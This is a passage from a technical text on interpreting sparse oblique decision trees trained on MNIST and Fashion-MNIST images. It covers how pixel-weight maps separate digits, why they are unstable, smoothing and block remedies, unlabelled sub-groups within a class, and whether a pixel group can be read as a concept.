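0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0      0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0      0  0  0  0  0
0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0      0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0      0  0  0  0  0
```

The split adds the values of three pixels in the top row, where a nine has its closing stroke, and sends an image right if the total is at least 1.5 (so the bias is −1.5). The total is 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.7 for the nine, which goes right, and 0.1 for the four, which goes left.

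The pixel group is contrastive, so it leaves out features that the two digits share. Every nine on this grid has a bar across the middle row, but the bar's pixels have zero weight because the four has the same bar. Other pixel groups could also separate these two images. The four has ink in the two top corners and the nine has none, so a split could put negative weights on the corners instead. A reader who saw only a map of those weights would learn where a four has ink but would not see the stroke at the top of the nine.

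The group also depends on which images reach the node. A seven whose top stroke fills the whole row scores 3.0 and goes right with the nines, and a one drawn down the middle column scores 1.0 and goes left with the fours. Neither would be a fault in this split, which only has to separate nines from fours, because splits higher up have to remove the sevens and ones. So the whole path from the root to a leaf describes the class, and the last split, such as "bright at the top" for a nine, only distinguishes it from the classes that remain.

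Because brightness is never negative, a person can also check a reading by changing the image. Blacking out the three pixels in any image makes its score 0 and sends it left, whatever the other 22 pixels look like. Painting them white makes the score 3.0 and sends the image right. Hada and colleagues use this arithmetic on neuron outputs. Setting all the outputs with positive weight at a node to zero sends every input left, and setting those with negative weight to zero sends every input right, provided the bias is close to zero, as it was in their trees. The bias in a pixel tree isn't always close to zero, so the sum has to include it.

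### The strokes that tell 4 from 9

The MNIST tree with 16 splits has a real split of this kind. Its root separates 4, 7 and 9 from the other seven digits, and sends 14,428 of the 48,000 training images to their side. The next test on that side checks for ink in the left-middle of the image, where a 4 or a 9 has a stroke and a 7 usually has none. It splits off 4,658 images as 7s, and the remaining 9,770 reach the split between 4 and 9. According to Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, the few non-zero weights of this split detect a horizontal stroke at the top. The split sends 4,886 images to the leaf for 4 and 4,884 to the leaf for 9.

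The tree applies the test for a top stroke to about a fifth of the images. This test would be useless for telling 7s from 9s, since most 7s also have a top stroke, but the earlier test for ink in the left-middle has already removed most 7s. Roughly, the tree labels an image 9 if it falls on the side of 4, 7 and 9 at the root, has ink in the left-middle and has a stroke across the top. It labels an image 4 if it meets the first two conditions but has no top stroke.

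Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali describe several other splits in this tree:

| Classes on the two sides | What the weights detect |
|---|---|
| 7 against 4 and 9 | Ink in the left-middle |
| 4 against 9 | A horizontal stroke at the top |
| 3 against 5 | A small vertical stroke |
| 0 against 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 | Ink in the centre but not at the sides |

They add that splits just above the leaves often separate digits that differ in only one or two strokes. The 4 and the 9 also end up side by side in a tree that Hada and colleagues trained on 800 neuron outputs of LeNet5, a small network for digits. That tree did not take pixels as direct input, so the pairing probably reflects how alike the two digits are and not just a quirk of one pixel tree.

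The same tree separates 3s from 5s at two nodes. At one, 2,911 images go left to a leaf for 5 and 2,859 go right to a leaf for 3. At the other, 1,923 go left to a leaf for 3 and 1,456 go right to a leaf for 5. A positive weight therefore favours 3 in one map and 5 in the other. Someone who compared them without looking at the leaves could easily conclude that the maps contradict each other.

"Separates 4 from 9" can be taken literally at this split. Both branches end in leaves, and TAO fits a split only to images that one branch gets right and the other gets wrong. A 7 that reaches this node gets a wrong label either way, so TAO fits the weights to 4s and 9s alone. Such descriptions are looser higher up the tree. For example, a badly written 9 might end up in the leaf for 4 if it went left at the root and in the leaf for 8 if it went right. It would then not affect the root's weights, although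 it is a 9. "Separates 4, 7 and 9 from the rest" is therefore a fair summary of where the images go, but TAO fitted the root's weights to a slightly different problem.

Hada, in *Approaches to Interpret Deep Neural Networks*, promises to identify both the features related to a single class and those that differentiate classes. A single split gives features that differentiate classes. Finding the features related to one class requires all the splits on its path, with the signs of the weights reversed wherever the path goes left.

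It isn't clear how many pixels each group in the 2018 tree contains. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali report that 0.22% of the weights are non-zero. If they mean the weights in the tree's 16 splits, that is about 28 of 16 × 784 = 12,544, or fewer than two pixels per split, which is hardly enough to pick out a stroke. If they mean the weights in the starting tree's 410 splits, it is about 44 pixels for each of the 16 splits, which fits the descriptions better.

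The tree with the clear split between 4 and 9 misclassifies one digit in ten. The tree with 37 splits makes little more than half as many mistakes on new images, but most 4s in it end up at other leaves. One leaf for 4 receives 1,435 training images and is next to a leaf for 7. Another receives 2,596, and the split above it separates it from a branch that contains 7s and 8s, among others. The two trees therefore give different contrasts between 4 and other digits. Neither set is wrong, but the set from the less accurate tree is easier to read.

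### What a non-zero weight means

The obvious way to read a map is to suppose that coloured pixels matter and white ones don't. Both halves of this can fail.

A coloured pixel can have the same average brightness in both classes. Suppose the classes are 4s and 9s, pixel $p$ lies on the stroke at the top of a 9, and pixel $q$ lies close by, where neither digit has a stroke. A thick pen blurs into both pixels and brightens each by the same amount $s$, which varies between writers from 0 to 0.7. Pixel $q$ then has brightness $s$ in both digits, while $p$ has $s$ in a 4 and $s + 0.3$ in a 9. Pixel $p$ alone separates the digits poorly, since its brightness might be 0.6 in a 4 written with a thick pen but only 0.3 in a 9 written with a thin one. But $p - q$ is always 0 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 9, so a split with a weight of 1 on $p$, a weight of −1 on $q$ and a threshold of 0.15 makes no mistakes.

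The map of this split shows $q$ as a negative pixel because its weight corrects $p$ for the thickness of the pen. The usual reading, that 4s have ink at $q$ and 9s don't, is false. Removing $q$ would cause mistakes, but its value alone doesn't help tell a 4 from a 9. This can be checked with the average training image at each leaf, which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali draw next to the weight maps. In such images $q$ would look the same for both digits, and its term in the formula for the gap between the two sides would be zero.

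White pixels are a worse problem, because there are so many of them. Let $L$ be the smooth training loss at a node, as a function of the node's weights. When training has found the best weights under a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, each pixel satisfies one of two conditions:

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right| = \lambda \;\text{ if } w_j \neq 0 \qquad\qquad \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right| \leq \lambda \;\text{ if } w_j = 0$$

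The derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight of pixel $j$ changed slightly and all the other weights stayed fixed. A zero weight therefore means that the pixel would add too little to what the chosen pixels already provide, though it might still do well without them. If two pixels have the same brightness in every image, their derivatives are always equal, so when only one of them has a non-zero weight, the other's derivative is exactly at the limit. A map of the derivatives would show which pixels are at or near the limit, while the weight map leaves them white.

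The VGG16 trees suggest that a penalty can remove many neurons from a tree with little loss of accuracy. A tree that Hada and colleagues trained with a very weak penalty used 4,423 neurons. The one they chose used 1,366 and made nine more mistakes on the 3,200 test images. Some of the missing neurons may have been useless, while others probably carried information that the remaining ones also carry, and we can't tell which from the weights. Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke are, if anything, a clearer case of duplicated information than the neurons of a trained network.

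### Why the group can move

The split on the small grid could have a single weight of 3 on the middle pixel of the top row instead of three weights of 1. The nine would then score 3.0 and the four 0.3, so both would go the same way as before, and the penalty would still be 3. But the map of the weights would show a dot instead of a horizontal stroke.

With thousands of training images, there is usually some reason to prefer one map, but the reason can be very small. Suppose a node can use only one of two neighbouring pixels, and they lead to the same decision for 990 of its 1,000 training images. Of the ten images on which they differ, the left pixel gets six right and the right pixel four. Training chooses the left pixel because of those two extra images, and the map shows it in colour and its neighbour in white.

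Now someone collects another 1,000 images from similar writers and trains again. Suppose the pixels again differ on ten images, and the left pixel has a 60% chance of being correct on each. The left pixel then does better in about 63% of such collections, the right pixel does better in about 17%, and they tie in the rest. In practice, the penalty may divide the weight between them instead of giving it all to one, but the division is just as sensitive to a few images.

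The tree's accuracy hardly changes when this happens, so the problem is easy to miss if the model is only checked in the usual way, by its error on new images. Two trees with the same error can have quite different pixels in colour. The claim that one pixel matters and the one beside it doesn't is much stronger than the claim that ink somewhere in that area matters, and only the weaker claim has a good chance of still holding when the tree is trained again.

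Broad patterns may well persist with a new training set. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali saw some splits reappear from different starting trees, including those that detect ink in the left-middle and a stroke at the top. But these runs used the same training images, so they don't show how much the exact pixels would change with new ones.

### Repeated fits, smoothing and regions

The most direct remedy is to train many trees, each on a different random sample of the training images, and count how often each pixel gets a non-zero weight. In the example with two neighbours, the left pixel would get one in roughly 60 to 80% of the trees and the right pixel in 20 to 40%, depending on how ties are broken. These percentages describe the data better than a single map with one coloured pixel and one white one. At the speed of the 2018 experiments, one to four minutes per tree, a hundred trees would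 take about two to seven hours.

The trees won't have the same shape, so the fifth node in one may be unrelated to the fifth node in another. One has to match splits by the classes they separate, for example by finding the split in each tree that separates most 4s from most 9s. If many of the trees have no such split, that is also worth reporting, because the contrast was then partly an effect of one tree's layout.

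Another remedy changes the training itself. Hehn and Hamprecht train oblique trees in which each test at first sends an image left or right with a certain probability. They make the tests steeper as training goes on and use ordinary yes-or-no tests in the finished tree, so each image follows one path, unlike in the soft trees of Bertsimas and colleagues. To make the weight maps readable, they add a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. For one split it is

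$$\mu \sum_{(j,k)} (w_j - w_k)^2$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, and $\mu$ sets the strength. This finally gives the algorithm the information that the flat list of pixels leaves out, namely which pixels are neighbours.

On the small grid, the penalty on absolute weights is the same for the stroke and the dot, so the choice depends on the smoothing penalty, which is much lower for the stroke. The dot is a single weight of 3 on the middle pixel of the top row. That pixel has three neighbours, so the smoothing penalty is 3 × 3² = 27 (leaving out $\mu$). The stroke is three weights of 1 in a row, which differ from their surroundings at five places, one at each end and three below, so its smoothing penalty is 5.

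Hehn and Hamprecht tried this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Without smoothing, the maps looked very noisy, and it was hard to make out any structure. With smoothing, the MNIST maps showed curved strokes and even whole digits, and the Fashion-MNIST maps showed the outlines of coats, trousers and sneakers. They report that smoothing did not reduce accuracy. They also tried it on electron microscope images of biological tissue, using windows of 31 by 31 pixels centred on the pixel the tree had to classify. The smoothed maps for these images showed the structure of membranes.

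Hehn and Hamprecht picked the clearest maps they could find for this comparison, both with and without smoothing, so it is weak evidence of what a typical split looks like. Their drawings of two whole trees, each four tests deep, are more informative. In the MNIST tree, one split just above the leaves shows a dark outline of a 6, and the images that match it go left to a leaf for 6. Another split has a dark stroke down the centre with brighter pixels around it, and separates the 1s. In the Fashion-MNIST tree, the maps for trousers and dresses are easy to recognise. The split that separates coats from pullovers and shirts is harder to interpret. Its map shows an upper-body garment, but Hehn and Hamprecht couldn't tell which kind, so a person can't see from the weights how the split separates these classes.

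Smoothing also has drawbacks. A penalty on squared differences doesn't push weights to exactly zero, so almost every pixel may keep some weight, and it is no longer useful to define the group as the pixels with non-zero weight. The reader has to judge by eye where a shape begins. The map is also smooth partly because of the penalty. Blurring random weights would produce blobs too, and people easily see things in blobs. The accuracy held up, so the smoother weights are compatible with the data, but so were the noisy ones.

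A map that looks like a pair of trousers still represents a split between trousers and the other classes that reached that node, though the outline can make readers forget this. The map may include parts that trousers share with those classes, because the smoothing penalty favours similar weights on neighbouring pixels. The sparse maps from TAO tend instead to keep only the few pixels that make a difference at the split and leave out most of the object.

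The easiest remedy, which needs no new training, is to divide the 28 by 28 image into 49 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and report the total weight in each block instead of naming single pixels. It is best to add up the positive and negative weights separately, since a block that contained both $p$ and $q$ from the thick-pen example would otherwise have a total of zero and look unused. If retraining moves a weight from one pixel to its neighbour, the block totals usually stay the same, changing only if the two pixels are in different blocks. Shifting the blocks by two pixels and adding up the weights again shows whether an edge has cut through a group.

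The best block size depends on the objects. In MNIST, a 4 by 4 block is about as wide as a pen stroke, so the totals can show that a split depends on the top of the image. They can't show whether a stroke there has a one-pixel gap, which a reader may want to know when looking at a hastily written 9.

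## Pixel groups that separate sub-groups within a class

Some people write a 7 with a short bar across the stem, and others don't. MNIST labels both kinds as 7, so separating them doesn't directly improve a tree's fit to the labels, but the tree may still do it. If crossed sevens end in one leaf and plain ones in another, the tree has divided the class into sub-groups that nobody labelled. The split where their paths diverge is the first place to look for the pixels that differ.

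A sub-group is a set of examples within one class that share a visible trait the labels don't record, such as crossed sevens. Researchers look for sub-groups by reading the leaves of a tree trained on the labels, clustering the images, or grouping images by how a trained classifier reaches its decisions about them.

### Why unlabelled sub-groups matter

Missing a sub-group can be more serious in medicine than when a classifier misreads crossed sevens. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The probability that the classifier scored a random image with a collapsed lung higher than a random image without one was 0.94 for collapsed-lung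 cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The classifier therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, and its overall score hid this.

One remedy is to have experts label the data more finely, but this only works for sub-groups that somebody has thought of. Later methods search for sub-groups automatically. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) clusters a network's internal features within each class, then retrains the network to do better on the cluster where it performs worst. *Domino* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) also produces written descriptions of the groups it finds.

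A tree can hint at where to look for sub-groups. In the VGG16 tree with one leaf per class, bald eagles share a branch with container ships, speedboats, killer whales and coral reefs, apparently because of the sea or sky behind them. Hada and colleagues warn that the network might badly misclassify an eagle standing on a road. Such eagles would be a sub-group with an unusual background that the label "bald eagle" doesn't distinguish from the rest.

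### Two leaves for one digit

A toy tree for 7s, 4s and 9s shows how leaves can divide a class. For simplicity, each test uses one pixel. The first test checks for ink in the left-middle of the image, and images without it go to a leaf for 7. The second test checks the remaining images for ink at the upper left, where a 4 or a 9 has a stroke. Later tests sort the images with ink there into 4s and 9s, and images without it go to another leaf for 7.

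Of 1,000 sevens, suppose 700 are plain, 200 have a crossbar, and 100 have no crossbar but a small hook at the left end of the top stroke:

| Digit | Ink in left-middle | Ink at upper left | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 7 | No | No | First leaf for 7 |
| Hooked 7 | No | Yes | First leaf for 7 |
| Crossed 7 | Yes | No | Second leaf for 7 |
| 4 or 9 | Yes | Yes | Leaves for 4 and 9 |

The crossbars had no influence on the first test, although the second leaf contains exactly the crossed sevens and the paths split at a pixel on the crossbar. When TAO fits a test, it excludes images that would get the right label down either branch, as both crossed and plain sevens would. Only the 100 hooked sevens affect the first test, because the second test would misclassify them as 4s or 9s. Without them, the first test would prevent no mistakes, the penalty would remove it, and all the sevens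 would share a leaf.

An oblique split could also put crossed and uncrossed sevens back in one group. Testing whether the two pixels sum to at least 1.5 separates every 7 from every 4 and 9 in one step. The tree then no longer shows that some sevens in the data are crossed.

In a TAO tree trained on labels, a split that only separates sevens from other sevens prevents no mistakes, so the penalty removes it. Two leaves for the same digit remain only if the splits leading to them are needed to separate out another digit. The method can therefore miss a sub-group that is obvious to the eye, and the sub-groups it does find depend on which other classes are in the dataset.

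The published pixel trees have several leaves for some digits. In the MNIST tree with 37 splits, at least three leaves have the label 7, and they receive 2,820, 1,846 and 180 training images. The second test on the path separates the largest of these leaves from the other two. On this side of the tree, the same test also separates most images classified as 1, 2 or 3 from most of those classified as 4, 5, 6 or 8, so its weights are a poor guide to how sevens differ from each other. In the sparser tree with 16 splits, all 4,658 images classified as 7 reach the same leaf, but the 0s have three leaves. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali describe the splits only by the digits they separate and don't name any sub-groups.

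The abstract of Hada's dissertation, *Approaches to Interpret Deep Neural Networks*, gives no example of a sub-group either. The trees trained on neuron outputs have only a few more leaves than classes. The main VGG16 tree has 20 leaves for 16 classes, and the LeNet5 tree has 14 leaves for ten digits, with two each for 2, 6, 7 and 9. Hada and colleagues observe that the average images at the LeNet5 tree's leaves are blurry because the digits in each leaf vary a lot in shape, which is evidence against the two leaves for 7 being two distinct kinds of 7.

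To find out how the sevens in two leaves differ, it is better to compare them without the other digits. One can subtract the average 7 in one leaf from the average 7 in the other, or train a new sparse split on the sevens alone, with the two leaves as labels. The new split's pixel group then describes a difference between sevens. The division of sevens into leaves comes from the images and labels of the whole dataset, without any other classifier.

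### Clustering the images first

Clustering doesn't need labels. The most common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. To look for kinds of 7, one would run k-means on the sevens alone, then train a tree to predict each image's cluster. The tree's splits would then be fitted to the differences between the clusters.

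Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022), in *Optimal Interpretable Clustering Using Oblique Decision Trees*, argue against finishing the clusters before fitting the tree, because a small tree can't reproduce them exactly. Their algorithm adjusts the clusters and the tree together. When it assigns an image to a cluster, it adds a penalty $\mu$ to the image's squared distance from every centre except that of the cluster the tree predicts. Suppose the squared distances from an image to two centres are 10.0 and 10.4, and the tree predicts the second cluster. With $\mu = 0.1$ the totals are 10.1 and 10.4, so the image stays in the first cluster. With $\mu = 0.5$ they are 10.5 and 10.4, so it moves to the second. After each round, TAO refits the tree to the new clusters and $\mu$ rises by 10%, until the clusters and the tree agree.

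Ordinary k-means, run on all of Fashion-MNIST with ten clusters and no labels, produced one cluster that was about half sandals and a quarter shirts, T-shirts and dresses. A sparse tree with 11 leaves assigned two leaves to this cluster. About 70% of the images in one leaf were sandals, and about 70% in the other were shirts, T-shirts or dresses. The paths to these leaves diverge at a split that uses pixels at the middle right, on the ankle side of the shoes. In this case, the dataset's labels confirm that the two leaves separate two kinds of item within one cluster.

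However, the result depends on the penalty. With a weaker penalty, the tree had 15 leaves and followed the k-means clusters more closely, but it put the odd cluster back in a single leaf, so it no longer separated the sandals from the shirts. It also spread another cluster over four leaves.

These sub-groups are a property of the images, but they depend on how distance is measured. Suppose a crossbar changes 8 pixels from 0 to 1, which adds 8 to the squared distance between two sevens. A thicker pen that brightens 60 pixels by 0.5 adds 60 × 0.25 = 15. So k-means may well group sevens by pen thickness before it groups them by crossbar. In the sparse Fashion-MNIST tree, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán found no particular pattern in the root's weights, except that brighter clothes went to the right. K-means also returns as many clusters as its user requests, so it will split the sevens into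 two groups if asked for two.

Even a real cluster may be of no interest. In a clustering of Amazon product reviews, one mixed cluster depended on a single "word", 34, which came from `&#34;`, the code for a quotation mark, left in some of the texts. The tree made this easy to spot because the split used only one feature.

The same laboratory has also combined trees with other ways of finding structure without labels. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022) use sparse oblique trees to explain maps that place similar examples close together, in *Learning Interpretable, Tree-Based Projection Mappings for Nonlinear Embeddings*. Carreira-Perpiñán and Gazizov (2024) give each leaf its own small linear map of the examples that reach it, in *The tree autoencoder model, with application to hierarchical data visualization*.

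### Grouping images by how a classifier decides

A network may classify crossed and plain sevens equally well but for different reasons. Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, look for such differences using SHAP, which gives each pixel a positive or negative share of a class's score. For each class, they collect the pixel shares of all images that the network assigns to it, compress each image's 784 shares to five numbers, and cluster the results without setting the number of clusters in advance. Two large clusters in one class suggest a sub-group.

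The researchers needed a case with a known answer, so they gave the digits 1 and 8 the same label and trained a network on the altered data. The network reached 97.92% accuracy but was never told which images were 1s and which were 8s. The pixel shares still formed two clusters in the merged class. Clustering the raw pixels did not separate the 1s from the 8s at any setting they tried, although it did separate 0s from 1s when they merged those digits. They repeated the procedure for all 45 pairs of digits but do not report an overall success rate.

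These sub-groups belong to the classifier, or more exactly to the images as the classifier weighs them. For a linear classifier, the SHAP share of pixel $j$ is (if one treats the pixels as independent)

$$w_j (x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the pixel's average brightness. Clustering the shares is then the same as clustering the images after stretching each pixel by its weight. If the classifier ignores the crossbar, those weights are zero and crossed sevens look like plain ones. Kage and Andreadis acknowledge this limit. A network that treats a class as a catch-all for whatever the other classes leave over may never learn the features that distinguish its sub-groups.

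In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) do something similar for photographs of animals. They modify a convolutional network so that each filter in its top convolutional layer responds to one part of the animal, such as the head or the feet. For each image, they then compute how strongly the score depends on each filter. The score might depend on the head for a standing bird and on the wings for a flying one. They call a pattern of dependence shared across images a decision mode.

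Their tree starts with every image as its own leaf and merges similar groups step by step, so it is a hierarchy of groups with no pixel tests. For a VGG16 network, the top level averaged 3.8 to 5 modes per category, depending on the dataset. The filter contributions given by a top-level mode only roughly match the actual ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their overlap was 0.21 to 0.23 for VGG16 and 0.33 to 0.47 for three other networks.

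A classifier's sub-groups can differ greatly from those in the images. In one dataset, Zhang and colleagues treated 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species as a single category, "bird". The VGG16 network had five top-level modes for these photographs. The modes would be of little help in sorting the birds by species, but they may show something about how this network recognises a bird.

### One class, cut in pieces

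Several leaves for one digit may not reflect distinct kinds of that digit. A leaf of an oblique tree is a convex region with flat sides, so if it contains two images, it also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. But the average of an upright 7 and a slanted 7 has two faint stems, and nobody would write a 7 that way. As the slant gradually increases, the images follow a curve through the space of pixel values, and a tree may need several leaves to cover it. The border between two of these leaves is then a point along the range of slants, with plenty of sevens on both sides.

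Even a class without dents can end up in several leaves. Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán show this for three centres. Suppose the centres are an average 1, an average 4 and an average 7, written $c_1$, $c_4$ and $c_7$, and each image belongs to the nearest. An oblique split can compare two distances exactly, because the squares of $x$ cancel:

$$\lVert x - c_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert x - c_4 \rVert^2 = 2\,(c_4 - c_1) \cdot x + \lVert c_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert c_4 \rVert^2$$

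The root tests whether the image is nearer to the centre for 1 or the centre for 4. The next split tests whether the image is nearer to the nearer of those two or to the centre for 7. This tree makes no mistakes, but it has two leaves for 7, one for sevens that look more like a 1 and one for sevens that look more like a 4. With ten centres, the same construction can have up to 512 leaves.

The average images of these two leaves would look different, but that would not show that there are two distinct styles of 7, because any cut through a single cloud of images gives two halves with different averages. The sevens on one side do look more like a 4, but the 1s and 4s determined where the tree made the cut.

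The leaf counts suggest that pixel trees commonly separate sub-groups within a class. For the same ten MNIST digits, the pixel tree with the best validation error has 38 leaves, while the tree trained on LeNet5's neuron outputs has 14 and is more accurate. The simplest explanation is that many of the extra leaves cover gradual variation in shape that the network's neurons have become insensitive to through training.

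### Telling the cases apart

A quick check is to plot the weighted sums of the sevens at the split that sends them to different branches. If crossed and plain sevens are two distinct kinds, the plot should have two humps with few images between them. If the split cuts through a continuous range, many sevens will lie close to the threshold. The plot should use held-out images, because a split with many weights can produce a gap between training images that does not appear in new ones. Small leaves need particular care because they receive few test images. For example, the leaf for 7 with 180 of the 48,000 training images would receive only about 38 of the 10,000 test images, and some of those might not be sevens.

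Refitting the tree to new samples of the training images shows whether the grouping is an accident. Leaves can't be matched directly between two trees, but one can take 1,000 held-out sevens and check, for each pair, whether the trees agree on putting the two images together or apart. If each tree puts 80% of the sevens in one leaf and 20% in another, two unrelated groupings would still agree on about 56% of pairs by chance, so only agreement above that level is evidence of a stable grouping. Hada and colleagues refitted their VGG16 tree from five random starting trees and got very similar results, but they compared the effects of switching off groups of neurons, not the sub-groups. Stability also doesn't answer the objection about curved boundaries, because the neighbouring digits may force the same cut between two slants in every refit.

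To test whether a grouping is visible, one could show people a few sevens from each of the two leaves and ask them to assign 100 new ones. They should not have seen the weights or the rule, because people who have been told about a crossbar will tend to find one. Someone who guesses has less than a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right. If people succeed, the leaves differ in a way they can see, but the sevens may still not fall into two distinct kinds. People can also tell strongly slanted sevens from upright ones, even though slant varies continuously.

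The merged-label test of Kage and Andreadis also works for trees, and how TAO fits splits helps predict the result. In the MNIST tree with 16 splits, the leaves for 4 and 9 come from the same split. If 4s and 9s shared a label, both branches would classify all of them correctly, and TAO would remove the split. The 0s and 9s would probably stay separate under a shared label, because they are on opposite sides of the root, which also has to separate several other digits. A tree may therefore pass the test for very different digits but fail it for similar ones. It may also fail to separate crossed 7s from plain ones, which are more alike than almost any two digits. Kage and Andreadis caution that merged classes may be much easier to separate than the sub-groups in real data.

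A closer imitation of real crossed sevens would be to draw a bar through the stem of half the plain sevens before training. The experimenter then knows which sevens have the bar, and can make it fainter or shorter to see when the tree stops separating them. If the tree never gives the barred sevens their own leaf, the experimenter can't conclude from a missing leaf that the data has no real crossed sevens.

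## When a pixel group can be read as a concept

The toy split between fours and nines adds up the values of three pixels in the top row and compares the total with 1.5. Someone looking at its weight map will probably say it tests whether the top of the digit is closed. That claims much more than the arithmetic supports, because "closed at the top" applies to digits of any size, anywhere on the page and in any colour of ink.

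Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali describe each split in their 16-split MNIST tree as a simple but high-level concept, and the path to a leaf as a series of "conceptual questions" that define a digit. They hedge this with "in a sense" and "arguably". How much hedging the claim needs depends on what else must be true for three bright pixels to count as a closed top.

### The step from pixels to a concept

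The reading of the toy split rests on three premises:

1. The group covers one visible part of the digit, the stroke across the top of a nine.
2. That place shows the same part in every image that reaches the split.
3. The test responds to that part and to nothing else.

If all three are true, an image goes to the side of the nines exactly when its top is closed. This works for the original nine and four, but small changes to them are enough to break it:

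| Image | Top closed? | Score | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine as drawn | Yes | 2.7 | Nines |
| Nine moved down one row | Yes | 0.0 | Fours |
| Nine with ink half as bright | Yes | 1.35 | Fours |
| Nine with black and white swapped | Yes | 0.3 | Fours |
| Nine with the middle of its top stroke erased | No | 1.7 | Nines |
| Four as drawn | No | 0.1 | Fours |
| Four with black and white swapped | No | 2.9 | Nines |

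### Does the group cover one part?

Some pixel groups don't correspond to any part of the object in the image. In the thick-pen example, the pixel with the negative weight lay beside the stroke, where neither digit has ink, and only corrected for the width of the pen.

Other groups cover several parts of the image. One split in the MNIST tree separates 0s from 1s, 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s by testing whether there is clearly more ink in the centre than at the sides. Suppose it subtracts the average brightness at the sides from the average brightness in the centre and requires a difference of at least 0.3. An image with 0.4 in the centre and 0 at the sides passes, and so does one with 0.9 in the centre and 0.5 at the sides. The second image has plenty of ink in both places, so "ink in the centre but not at the sides" would be an inaccurate description of the split.

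A group can also cover the whole object. Hehn and Hamprecht describe their smoothed maps as templates, where an image is more likely to take the right branch the better it matches the map. A map shaped like a pair of trousers would naturally be named "looks like trousers", which only repeats the class label. A reader learns roughly what trousers look like in this dataset, but not which part of them matters.

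### Does the same place show the same part?

The nine shifted down one row still has its whole loop and has lost only the last pixel of its stem, but its top stroke is now in row 2, where the weights are zero.

A weighted sum over a larger group of pixels can tolerate some movement. With weights of 1 on the middle three pixels of both row 1 and row 2, the nine scores 2.7 in either position. But if a four moves up one row, its crossbar enters row 2 and it scores 3.0, so it now counts as a nine. The group can therefore be enlarged only until it reaches the pixels of the next stroke.

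No choice of weights removes the problem entirely. The sum stays the same wherever a single bright pixel lies only if all the weights are equal, and then it measures only the total amount of ink.

*Manitest* (2015) presents a method for scoring how well classifiers tolerate geometric changes to an image. On MNIST, a linear classifier and a support vector machine with a curved boundary both scored poorly compared with the others tested. Both improved when their training data included transformed images. An oblique split is a linear classifier, so it should also tolerate geometric changes poorly.

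One could train a pixel tree on shifted digits too. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, became much less sensitive to shifts after training on MNIST digits moved by up to 8 pixels. A pixel tree would probably gain less, because the top stroke of a nine could then be in any of 17 rows, and in many of them it would overlap with the crossbars of other digits. The pixel groups would have to spread out, and the weight maps would be harder to read.

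Networks don't handle shifts perfectly either. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that moving a pattern by a single pixel can change a modern network's output a great deal. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) reports an experiment that divided a canvas into nine areas and showed a network only two classes of character in each. The training images covered the whole canvas, but the network couldn't recognise characters in areas where their class had never appeared. A classifier that fails on shifted images may therefore still have learned something like the concept, but its failure shows that the concept's name covers more images than it can handle.

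#### Why digits make the reading look good

On MNIST, a pixel tree can usually treat "ink near the top of the image" as "ink near the top of the digit" because the dataset's creators scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and put its centre of mass at the centre of the image. The ink is always light on black, and nothing else appears in the image. A phone photo of a handwritten 9 needs the same preparation before the tree's rules apply to it.

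The three premises therefore depend partly on how the images were prepared. Reading a pixel group as "closed at the top" may work well for MNIST, but a tree's success there is weak evidence that the same pixels would mean the same thing in another collection.

#### Dark on light

Swapping black and white turns a brightness of $x$ into $1 - x$, so the toy split's score goes from $s$ to $3 - s$. Since the threshold is half of 3, every image that isn't on the threshold moves to the other side of the split.

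Suppose a split tests for long sleeves by adding up the brightness of four pixels where a sleeve would be and requiring a total of at least 1.6. In the prepared Fashion-MNIST images, a dark shirt appears light on black. If its fabric has a brightness of 0.8, a long-sleeved shirt scores 3.2 and a sleeveless one scores 0. In the original photographs, before inversion, the shirts are dark on white. The long-sleeved shirt then scores 0.8 and the sleeveless one scores 4.0, because the four pixels show only white background, so the split misclassifies both shirts.

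Inverting every image doesn't solve this completely. A nearly white shirt's brightness drops from 0.9 in the photograph to 0.1 after inversion, and its sleeve scores only 0.4. The split tests whether the area where sleeves usually are contains fabric darker than the background.

No choice of weights lets a linear test accept both an image of a shirt and its negative without also accepting a uniform grey image with no shirt. A linear test that accepts two images must also accept their average, and the average of an image and its negative is the same mid-grey everywhere. A tree can handle both cases with two splits, one for light sleeves and one for dark ones, but then no single pixel group represents "sleeve".

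#### Ordinary photographs

In photographs of animals and vehicles, the middle pixel may show a cat's ear in one image, its flank in another and the sofa behind it in a third, so a pixel group doesn't represent any particular part. This is probably a large part of why ordinary decision trees do so badly on such images. AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) reports that their accuracy is up to 40% lower than that of neural networks on image datasets.

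The position of the background often varies less between photographs than the position of the object. Sky tends to be at the top and road or grass at the bottom, so a split may well be accurately read as "blue at the top". It would be a mistake to call that split "has wings" just because most of the images that pass it show aeroplanes or birds.

### Does the test respond to anything else?

"Closed" means that the stroke has no gap. A sum can't detect a gap, because a bright pixel makes up for a dark one. The nine with the middle of its top stroke erased still scores 1.7, while an unbroken nine in fainter ink scores 1.35, so any threshold low enough to count the unbroken nine as closed also counts the broken one.

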